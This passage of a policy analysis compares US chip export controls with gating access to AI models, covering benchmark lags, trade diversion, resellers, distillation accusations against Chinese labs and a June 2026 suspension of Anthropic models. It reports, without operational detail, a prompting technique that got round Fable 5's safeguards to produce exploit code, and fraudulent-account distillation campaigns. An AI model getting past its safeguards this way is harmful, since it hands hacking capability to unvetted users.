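The choice of tests explains the widest differences. DeepSeek's report used public tests on which V4 Pro did about as well as American models two months older. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on. On one of these, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. On three mathematics contests the two models were within three points. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points on CAISI's scale, where each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so it would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task where V4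 Pro has an even chance.

Artificial Analysis, a company that rates models, gives 58 per cent of its index to agent tasks and short coding problems, according to scaling01. Kimi K3 is very good at these, but it did worse on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where it was behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

The estimated lag also depends on which models analysts match. Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's previous model, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0), released eight and a half months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. The lag could therefore be five months or eight and a half.

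Some analysts report the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put it at 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 per cent. Such figures shrink as tests get easier for everyone, even if the difference in ability stays the same. Suppose the leader always has three times the follower's odds of solving a task:

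| Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| 99% | 97% | 2 points |

All these lags are measured from public release, so they also depend on what American labs choose to release. Both scaling01 and Froman note that the labs have been holding back their strongest models. If a developer restricts access to a model and evaluators leave it out of the comparison, the measured lag shrinks even though no Chinese lab has improved. After K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had "caught up", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* That claim is most plausible for models on general sale. Over a broad range of tasks, a lag of four to eight months fits the evidence better. *On Kimi K3*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, gives a median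 guess of six months.

### How much of the lag the controls explain

None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the October 2022 rule, so it has no earlier period to compare with. A rough calculation can at least show how large a lag the chip shortage alone would produce. If capability depended only on the computing power used in training, a lab with 1/R of the leader's power would reach each level late by:

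lag in months = 12 × ln R ÷ ln g

Here g is the factor by which the computing power of leading training runs grows each year, which McGuire puts at 4.2. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be 19 months behind. If better methods also doubled everyone's efficiency each year, g would be 8.4 and the lag would be 13 months.

The measured average lag of seven months is much shorter, and matches what the formula gives for a lab with 29 to 43 per cent of the leader's computing power. Chinese labs may have made up the difference by copying published methods, training on American models' answers or concentrating their chips on fewer projects. Capability may also depend less on computing power than the formula assumes. In any of these cases, the controls could have delayed Chinese labs by several months without producing a lag as large as the gap in chips would suggest.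 Miller's "not really" and McGuire's "six to eight months" are then both defensible descriptions.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes DeepSeek's success partly to the failures of earlier controls, and argues that controls can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts. The November 2026 remote-access rule is a chance to test that claim, because it targets the largest legal source of restricted computing power. Rented chips made up about a third of what Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. In the formula, losing all of them would add 2 to 3.5 months to the lag.

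Press forecasts are similar. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). These are expectations, and the formula leaves out a lot, so the agreement between the forecasts and the formula is only mild support.

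American labs tightened their defences against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, in the same month as the chip rule. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two as hitting Chinese developers together. If the lag does grow by 2027, that would show that the combination works, but not how much of the effect came from chips.

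### What China bought from other countries

Trade data allow a cleaner test of the narrower question of what happens when one country restricts its exports and others do not fully follow. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the EU's Joint Research Centre, estimates the effect of four rounds of American controls, from June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. It uses monthly export data from the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore between January 2017 and August 2024, covering 17 categories of chipmaking equipment, 13 of chips and 2 of wafers. It leaves out restrictions on individual companies such as Huawei.

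Their method, a triple difference, compares exports before and after a control, of controlled and uncontrolled products, and to China and other destinations. Suppose European sales of a controlled type of machine rise by 60 per cent in China and 10 per cent elsewhere, while sales of uncontrolled machines rise by 20 per cent in China and 5 per cent elsewhere. The estimated effect is (60 − 10) − (20 − 5), or 35 percentage points. This removes the effects of worldwide booms in a product and of general changes in trade with China. The actual estimates come from regressions that do the same for every country, product and month, run separately for American exports and everyone else's.

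| Exports to China | Estimated effect of the US controls |
|---|---|
| American chips | −21% |
| American chipmaking equipment | No significant effect |
| Other countries' chipmaking equipment | +66% |
| EU equipment alone | +139% |
| Japanese equipment alone | +65% |

Other countries' equipment sales to China rose about $11.45 billion above their annual average before the controls. The increase appeared after about eight months and lasted. Most of it followed the November 2023 round of controls, which raised these sales by 74 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the October 2022 round. Other countries' chip sales to China rose briefly and then fell. Taiwan, whose chip industry is closely tied to the American one, was the only exporter to sell China less of both chips and equipment.

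Bonnet and colleagues conclude that acting alone had unintended effects and that coordinated controls may work better. The evidence for some diversion is good, but 66 per cent is probably an overestimate. A triple difference cannot separate the effect of the controls from other changes that affect only China and only the controlled products. In the same years, Beijing was funding new chip factories that needed this kind of machine. Chinese buyers also had reason to stock up in 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands were introducing their own controls. American equipment sales did not fall significantly, so China seems to have bought extra machines as well as replacing American ones.

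The study measures the value of trade, and a billion dollars of older machines does not make the chips that a billion dollars of EUV machines would. China spent much more on foreign equipment and still could not buy an EUV machine. The paper therefore supports Castro on the unintended consequences of acting alone without contradicting McGuire on advanced chips. Bonnet and colleagues also cite research on innovation, which is closer than trade value to the outcome Castro cares about. It found that Chinese companies that relied on American imports innovated more after the controls, while their American suppliers innovated less.

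### Chips and model access compared

The experience with chips helps predict the effects of gating only where chips and models are alike. This table compares chips with access to a developer-hosted model and rates how well the chip evidence supports each prediction.

| Property | AI chips | Model access | Prediction for gating | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or digital | Goods that cross borders | Messages over a network | Leakage starts sooner, but developers can see more of it | Moderate |
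| One more copy | Needs more silicon and memory | Almost free if the weights are open | One good open-weight model can supply everyone excluded | None |
| Suppliers | One for EUV machines, three for HBM | Several, in at least two countries | Users of a model that one developer gates move to others | Strong |
| Revocation | Impossible after sale | Immediate | Users lose access at once and later prefer suppliers who can't cut them off | Moderate |
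| Wait for a substitute | Three to four years | Four to eight months | A gate on a fixed level of capability buys months | Weak |
| Equipment up the chain | Tools and memory, which controls can reach | Chips and researchers, which gating leaves alone | Gating slows rival labs less than tool controls do | Strong |
| Learning by use | Very little | Answers can train a rival model | Gating slows labs that rely on distillation | None |

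Chip rental is the closest precedent for digital access. Chinese companies gained at least as much computing power from renting as from smuggling, because renting needed no shipment, shell company or customs form. Getting access to a hosted model is even easier because it takes only an account. But the developer's own computers handle every question, so the developer has records that could expose a customer using a false identity, while Nvidia has no such records for a smuggled chip. The rating is only moderate because Washington has restricted chip rental for less than three weeks.

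Models are much easier to copy than chips. Huawei must make another processor, with its own memory, to serve another customer, but once Moonshot had published K3's weights, any number of companies could host it. Moonshot itself charges $3 per million tokens, more than the price of some versions of the American flagships. Hosts still need chips, and McGuire told Froman that K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and that American firms make almost all the chips it runs on. He would therefore ban the use of American chips to run Chinese models anywhere. Without some such rule, restricting access to American models does not limit the supply of Chinese substitutes.

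The chip record is clearest on the number of suppliers. China could not replace ASML's EUV machines, but it could buy other equipment from Europe and Japan. The market for language models is more like the market for that other equipment. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) reported that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, all came from different Chinese companies and were all open-weight. Users chose them mainly because they were cheaper, and American models were still on sale, so this was not an effect of gating. But their popularity does show that alternatives are available, at least for the routine work that makes up most corporate use. If only one developer's model has a certain ability, that developer is in ASML's position until another lab catches up.

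Hosted access can also end overnight. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Commerce Department's private letter to Anthropic in June 2026 restricted use of its models from abroad and by foreign nationals inside the United States. Customers could save the models' answers, but they couldn't stockpile access in advance, as Chinese firms had done with Samsung's memory. Castro argues, however, that companies can't build large businesses on technology that the next rule might take away. Chinese buyers learned this from Washington's reversals on the H20, and customers in allied countries could reach the same conclusion. An open-weight model has an advantage for them because its developer can't withdraw it. It is unclear how much weight the chip precedent deserves, since Beijing's own policy also discouraged Chinese companies from returning to Nvidia.

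Chinese chips trail American ones by years, but Chinese models trail by months, so the chip record is a poor guide to how long substitutes for models take. The relevant time for an already restricted model is how much longer rivals will need to match it. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026 under its Glasswing project, without a general release. scaling01 projected from earlier trends that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's estimated score between late December 2026 and early March 2027, about 8.6 to 11 months after launch. But Chinese labs could still use leading American models during the period those trends cover, and catching up could take longer without that access.

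The most important difference is that restricting access to a model leaves a lab with the means to build its own. A Chinese lab that loses access to an American model still has its chips, researchers, data and code, whereas SMIC, without EUV machines, is at a disadvantage in every generation of chips it makes. Restricting model access is therefore more like the ban on finished chips, which gave Huawei customers, than the controls on tools and memory, which kept Huawei from supplying them all. It has no equivalent of the memory control, and if it sends paying customers to Moonshot, it helps fund the next Chinese model.

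This contrast is not absolute, because AI researchers also use models to write code and run experiments, so a leading model is partly a tool for making the next one. How much a rival lab would slow down without it depends on how much worse the lab's own models are at that work. On writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently, scaling01 ranks Moonshot's K3 alongside Anthropic's Fable 5, the strongest American model on general sale at the time, so Moonshot would lose little, at least for that task.

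Gating could do something chip controls can't, mainly by limiting distillation. Running software on an Nvidia chip teaches an engineer almost nothing about how to make one, but a model's answers can be used to train another model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, which found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for the chip curbs. McGuire points out that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude, although a model could also pick up that habit from Claude's answers on the public web.

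US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who say this was not the only reason for the companies' progress. McGuire himself says that distillation can replace only part of the training process. If that part is large, restricting access to American models could slow Chinese labs more than the comparison with chips suggests, unless they can get the same outputs through someone else's account.

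## Reaching restricted models through resellers, foreign subsidiaries and distillation

Chinese users reach American models on a large scale through other people's accounts. Many buy access from resellers, and some large companies buy it through a subsidiary in a country that the developer serves. AI labs also collect the models' answers for distillation.

| Route | Closest parallel among chips | Legal position | What the developer can see |
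|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | Smuggling | Breaks the developer's terms, often with false identities or stolen cards | An account that looks like a foreign customer's |
| Foreign subsidiary | Renting chips abroad | Legal, though a developer's own terms may forbid it | The customer's name and its questions |
| Distillation | None | Legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms | Unusual patterns of questions |

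### Resale at a tenth of the list price

A reseller holds accounts outside China, passes its customers' questions to the model and returns the answers. According to 안 (2026), in the ZDNet Korea column *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, The Information reported in October 2026 that six of about thirty tenants in an office building in Haidian, Beijing's university district, were resellers. The Information estimated that China had thousands or tens of thousands of sellers. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab had found in May that access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, sold for as little as 10 per cent of the list price. 안 discloses a business tie to MiniMax, one of the labs that Anthropic accuses of distillation.

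Smuggled chips cost Chinese buyers 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, because the controls made them scarce. A price of a tenth of list suggests that Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers has caused no comparable scarcity. It also makes good access look easier to get than it is, because resellers cut their costs and make money in other ways:

- They pay little for what they sell. Some use free trial credits, split one subscription among many customers or pay with stolen cards, so Anthropic and the cardholders bear part of the cost.
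- They may supply a cheaper model under the name of a better one. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 resellers. A service sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 on a medical test, compared with nearly 84 for the same model bought from Google.
- They can sell their customers' conversations as training data. Qian had no evidence in May that they did so systematically. In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought records of conversations with Claude from outside vendors.

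Swapping models can't account for the whole discount. If half the answers came from the real model, each real answer would still cost only 20 per cent of the list price, and it would cost the full list price only if nine in ten answers were fake. Customers also risk exposing their data and losing service when Anthropic closes an account. A student writing code may not mind these risks, but a bank would, so the ban probably restrains large companies more than individuals.

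Closing accounts has little lasting effect. According to Qian, each business in the trade handles only one or two steps, so others soon replace any that Anthropic shuts out. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that served life-science researchers in countries where it does not sell, and the operator was back within days. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a single network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Chip smuggling seems to be more concentrated. Two cases made up nearly nine-tenths of the diverted computing power in Epoch AI's list, so breaking up a few large operations might stop much of it.

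Resellers depend on the developer selling widely outside the banned country. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. It may have missed some, but there are few accounts to borrow or imitate when a model has only a short list of known customers. Resale therefore weakens a ban on a country much more than it weakens a rule that limits sales to approved customers.

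### Sales to subsidiaries in Singapore

Some Chinese companies can buy AI services through foreign subsidiaries, without a reseller. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a *Financial Times* investigation relayed in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military, but the listing does not make these sales illegal.

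American rules are stricter about ownership for chips than for access to models. A seller would need a licence to supply Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary with an Nvidia H200, but the subsidiary can buy access to an American model running on much better chips.

Chinese companies got at least as much computing power from renting chips, the closest parallel to buying model access through a foreign subsidiary, as from smuggling them. Outsiders can't tell whether subsidiaries also provide at least as much model access as resellers do, because neither OpenAI nor Google has published how much the three subsidiaries buy. Individual programmers probably rely mainly on resellers, while a large company with lawyers and confidential code has good reason to prefer a contract.

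These sales allow some safeguards but do little to slow a rival lab. OpenAI and Google know who the customer is, can watch for misuse and can end the contract, unlike the developer of an open-weight model. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions. But once an answer has reached Singapore, OpenAI can't easily tell who else in the company reads it.

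Some companies seem to have got around Anthropic's ban on majority Chinese-owned customers. In July 2026 Anthropic stepped up its detection after reports that Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). Anthropic now asks some users to verify their identity when it suspects resale or use from a country it does not serve, and bans those who fail.

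If Anthropic alone tightens its rules, a Chinese company may find it easiest to switch to OpenAI or Google in Singapore. European and Japanese chip-equipment makers likewise sold more to China after Washington tightened its controls. Washington can't directly order a European equipment maker to stop, but one American rule could cover all the leading American models. The excluded companies would then have to choose between resellers and Chinese models.

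### How a model's answers become training data

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. AsiaOne describes a typical project, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

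During this training, the student reads a question and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. For each token, the training program calculates a penalty:

penalty = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

The penalty is 1.61 if the student gave the teacher's next word a probability of 20 per cent, and 0.22 if it gave it 80 per cent. The program adjusts the student's weights slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next batch. After enough batches, the student also tends to work through new questions the way the teacher would.

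In the original distillation method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student model learned the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible next word, for example 70 per cent for one and 25 per cent for another. A user of a hosted model normally sees only the word it produces, which gives a student less information. The Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore says that "synthetic data" is a better description of the current practice.

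A teacher model can also write exercises and grade the student model's answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, used it to write tasks and filter training data. These uses matter for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the student attempts problems and the training program rewards good attempts.

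Distillation works well for teaching selected skills to a smaller, cheaper model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it was attractive because a lab could keep the answer to an expensive question and reuse it. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can greatly improve coding, reasoning and the use of software tools with fewer exchanges (each a request and its answer) than Chinese labs have collected. The improvement can extend to subjects that hardly appear in the exchanges, because better general reasoning helps with nearly every task.

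Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the student's developer still needs plenty of computing power. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, says that labs mostly use teachers' answers to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The biggest gains then come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and the lab has to run that stage on its own chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely heavily on distillation could be left waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

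The closest equivalent to distillation for chips is taking a processor apart to study it. An engineer may learn how the chip works this way but still needs a factory to make one. A lab can train directly on a restricted model's saved answers and keep using them after it loses access, whereas Huawei used up its stockpile of foreign memory chips. The saved answers lose value as newer models appear.

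### The accusations against Chinese labs

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. By September it had extended the accusation to seven companies and published much larger numbers for five of them:

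| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals can't be compared directly because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek collected more than three times as many exchanges a day. The increase since February may partly reflect better detection. Many of the exchanges also weren't answers that a student model could copy. Zhipu used most of its share to clean up data it already had, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and study new model designs.

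According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent Claude questions from their own customers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model. Some people who thought they were using a Chinese model were therefore using an American one, which makes counts of Kimi's users an unreliable measure of how far Chinese models have replaced American ones.

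OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a February memo to the House committee on China. The memo refers to "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and to new methods of evading OpenAI's defences, according to Bloomberg's account, relayed by Taipei Times (2026). Just Security reports that Google's threat researchers documented similar attempts to copy its Gemini models. In a White House memo, the science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

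On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese AI companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models. It also said DeepSeek's published training cost for V3 leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The advisory says DeepSeek had run organised distillation campaigns since late 2024. V3 came out that December, so the campaigns probably contributed more to later models than to V3.

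Beijing has denied the accusations while defending the practice. China's commerce ministry replied to the claims about Kimi K3 in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that Washington had ignored how quickly Chinese models follow American ones. A very short gap would leave little time to copy, but it wouldn't rule out distillation. Developers mostly train on the copied model's answers late in the process, and Anthropic says that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

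The ministry's answer to the September advisory, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), said that American companies distil Chinese models extensively and called developers' geographic restrictions unfair. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. But Chinese labs publish those models for others to use, while Anthropic forbids training a rival on Claude without permission. An estimate of what gating would do depends on how much the labs gain, not on whether they have permission.

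China's internet regulator took the accusations more seriously than other parts of the government did. According to The Information, as cited by 안, it questioned all seven companies in Anthropic's September report, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot and sent officials to interview their staff. It was probably concerned that customers' data had left China, since some of the forwarded requests contained police and surveillance records. The investigation makes Anthropic's account of the forwarding more credible but does not confirm its figures.

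Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, since it competes with these labs and supports export controls. A Reuters review of Chinese documents, which did not rely on Anthropic's data, also found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. This establishes that the practice is widespread, but it is harder to determine how much worse Chinese models would be without it.

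### How much distillation adds

American officials think distillation adds a great deal to Chinese models, and one told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason those models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says that Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, which is compatible with either view.

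Test scores don't settle the question. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a Washington think tank that wants stronger defences against distillation, tracks the gap on Epoch AI's index with approximate readings from a chart:

| Date | American lead on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 points |
| January 2025 | about 3 points |
| November 2025 | about 9 points |
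| After Kimi K3 (July 2026) | about 5 points |

The gap narrowed mostly before 2025, but the DeepSeek campaigns described in the American advisory began only in late 2024. The gap then widened during 2025, while those campaigns were running. Smaller distillation projects existed earlier, and the gap might have widened more without the campaigns, but the timing makes it hard to credit distillation with most of China's catching up. SCSP says that such scores can't separate Chinese engineering from gains due to distillation.

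The gap in computing power is a stronger argument that distillation has a large effect. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By the earlier formula, a tenfold shortage alone would put a lab 13 to 19 months behind, but the measured average is seven months. Distillation may explain some of the difference, and so may the Chinese labs' own methods. mtslive's *America First* notes that American labs have since adopted some of those methods.

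*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes what Chinese labs produce with their own computing power, talent and data from what they get from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the help that researchers get from American models. Restricting access to American models could affect distillation and researchers' use of them, but not chip smuggling, purchases of training environments or espionage.

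We therefore need to estimate the share of a rival lab's progress that comes from access to gated models, either as teachers for distillation or as research assistants. If the share is 10 per cent, a lab that loses all access for a year makes 10 per cent less progress and falls 1.2 months further behind.

For a low case, suppose the Zyphra researcher is right that distilled answers mainly help a model get started. Labs could then replace them with answers from Chinese experts or open models, though this would be slower and cost more. If that added ten days to Moonshot's six-month release cycle, the lab would progress about 5 per cent more slowly. The ten days are an assumption, but on this reasoning a loss of days or weeks is more plausible than one of months.

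The high case starts from the nine months that computing power can't explain, which is the difference between the middle of the 13-to-19-month range, 16 months, and the measured seven. If distillation is the "main reason" Chinese labs did better, as the American official believes, it might account for two-thirds of the nine, or six months. The large campaigns began in late 2024, about 20 months before Kimi K3, and six months is 30 per cent of that time. Attributing all nine months to distillation would raise the share to 45 per cent, but would leave nothing for Chinese engineering or for methods that American labs published.

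| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rivals' progress that comes from access | 5% | 30% |
| Extra lag after a year with no access | 0.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Extra lag after a year if the gate cost labs half that benefit | 0.3 months | 1.8 months |

The true figure is probably in the lower half of this range. Ahmed thinks the chip controls and the distillation crackdown together could widen the lag to nine months, about two months above the recent average. If that increase came within a year, the two measures would reduce Chinese labs' progress that year by about 17 per cent, and distillation would account for only part of the reduction. The share could rise, however, as better models do more of the AI research. Alibaba's use of Claude to develop its own training systems is an early example.

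Blocking half of the labs' exchanges would probably reduce their benefit by much less than half. Anthropic says that labs can make large gains with fewer exchanges than they have already taken, so they could lose many accounts and still collect enough. They can also switch to a different model. Zhipu tried to collect material on cybersecurity from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards made the results too poor. Its staff then switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, which they judged less well protected. Restricting one strong model therefore deprives a rival only of what it could learn from that model and not from the best one it can still reach.

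## Users who switch to other models

Most people who lose access to a model want it for work such as writing code or sorting documents, not for training a rival, and another model can often do that work. The largest test of how such users behave came in June 2026, when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models three days after their release.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against its use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote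 code showing how to exploit one of them.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, kept working.

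The department had used such letters before, but for goods such as chips. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply these laws to the mere use of a model. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

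The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials were worried about the bypass, which might expose the underlying model's hacking capabilities. Some reports add that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it, but Tech Policy Press notes that this account comes from a single source.

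Anthropic disputed the danger. It repeated the Amazon test on other models and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order withheld something that foreign users could readily get from a Chinese model. The government's best reply is that it was worried about what a broader bypass might unlock, which a test of one narrow technique can't settle.

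The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June the government dropped the licence requirement for both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to find and repair weaknesses in its models, tell the government about malicious use, and work with officials on standards for later releases, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

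Fable 5 came back on 1 July as a slightly worse product. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and after that they had to pay for it separately. Some programmers may have stayed away in July because of these changes rather than the suspension.

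### What each group of users lost

| Users | Lost on 12 June | Could still use | Access returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public and businesses, in all countries | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, open-weight models | 1 July |
| Selected US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | The same models, with weaker hacking skills | 26 June |
| Other Glasswing partners | Mythos 5, or the prospect of it | The same | Still under discussion on 30 June |
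| Anthropic's foreign staff | Both | Older Claude models | Mythos 5 on 26 June, Fable 5 on 1 July |

The episode has a great advantage over the chip controls as an experiment. It came without warning, and there was almost no leakage because Anthropic shut the models down completely. A reseller in Beijing could not get access by borrowing an American account, since Fable 5 had stopped working on all of them. Users could only wait or switch to other models.

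The complete shutdown also left no natural comparison group. If Anthropic had cut off only foreigners, researchers could have compared their behaviour with that of Americans who kept Fable 5. The shutdown came just three days after users got the model. The research firm Forrester judged that few companies had built much on it by then, though Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report of businesses whose work stopped midway. A cut-off after a year of use would have hurt far more, so the June results probably understate how many users would switch after losing a model they relied on.

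### Traffic on OpenRouter during the suspension

The best public data come from the marketplace OpenRouter. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, used the platform's daily figures to calculate each developer's share of the tokens that users sent to models. Grouped by country, the shares were:

| Share of tokens sent | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
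| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

GLM-5.2, a new open-weight model, seems to have won most of its users from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent, although the post argues that it took the share Anthropic lost. GLM-5.2 went from nothing to 6.7 per cent of traffic in a fortnight while Anthropic lost 3.1 points, but the five Chinese companies' combined share was about the same at the end of June as at the beginning.

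Anthropic's loss is also smaller than it looks. Its share fell 3.1 points from Fable 5's launch week, but only 1.5 points from the week before. Total traffic grew by a third over the month, and Anthropic's rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week to about 5.6 trillion in the last. After the launch week, OpenAI gained roughly 0.6 trillion tokens a week, nearly twice what Anthropic lost, so it could have taken in every departing customer by itself.

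The daily traffic also fits interest in a new release much better than a search for something to replace Fable 5. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, programmers looking for a Chinese replacement could have used the older GLM-5.1, but it handled 50 billion tokens, fewer than its usual 63 billion. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and to 345 billion on Wednesday. By Friday most of that traffic had moved to GLM-5.2.

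*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes GLM-5.2 as the market's reply to the order and says that Z.ai released it the next day, 13 June, though it drew no traffic on OpenRouter until the 16th. Even four days is too short to train a model, so Z.ai must have started before the order. The order did let Z.ai tell customers that no government could take the model away once they had downloaded it. That pitch may have won some users, but a strong new coding model at about a tenth of Fable 5's price would have won many anyway.

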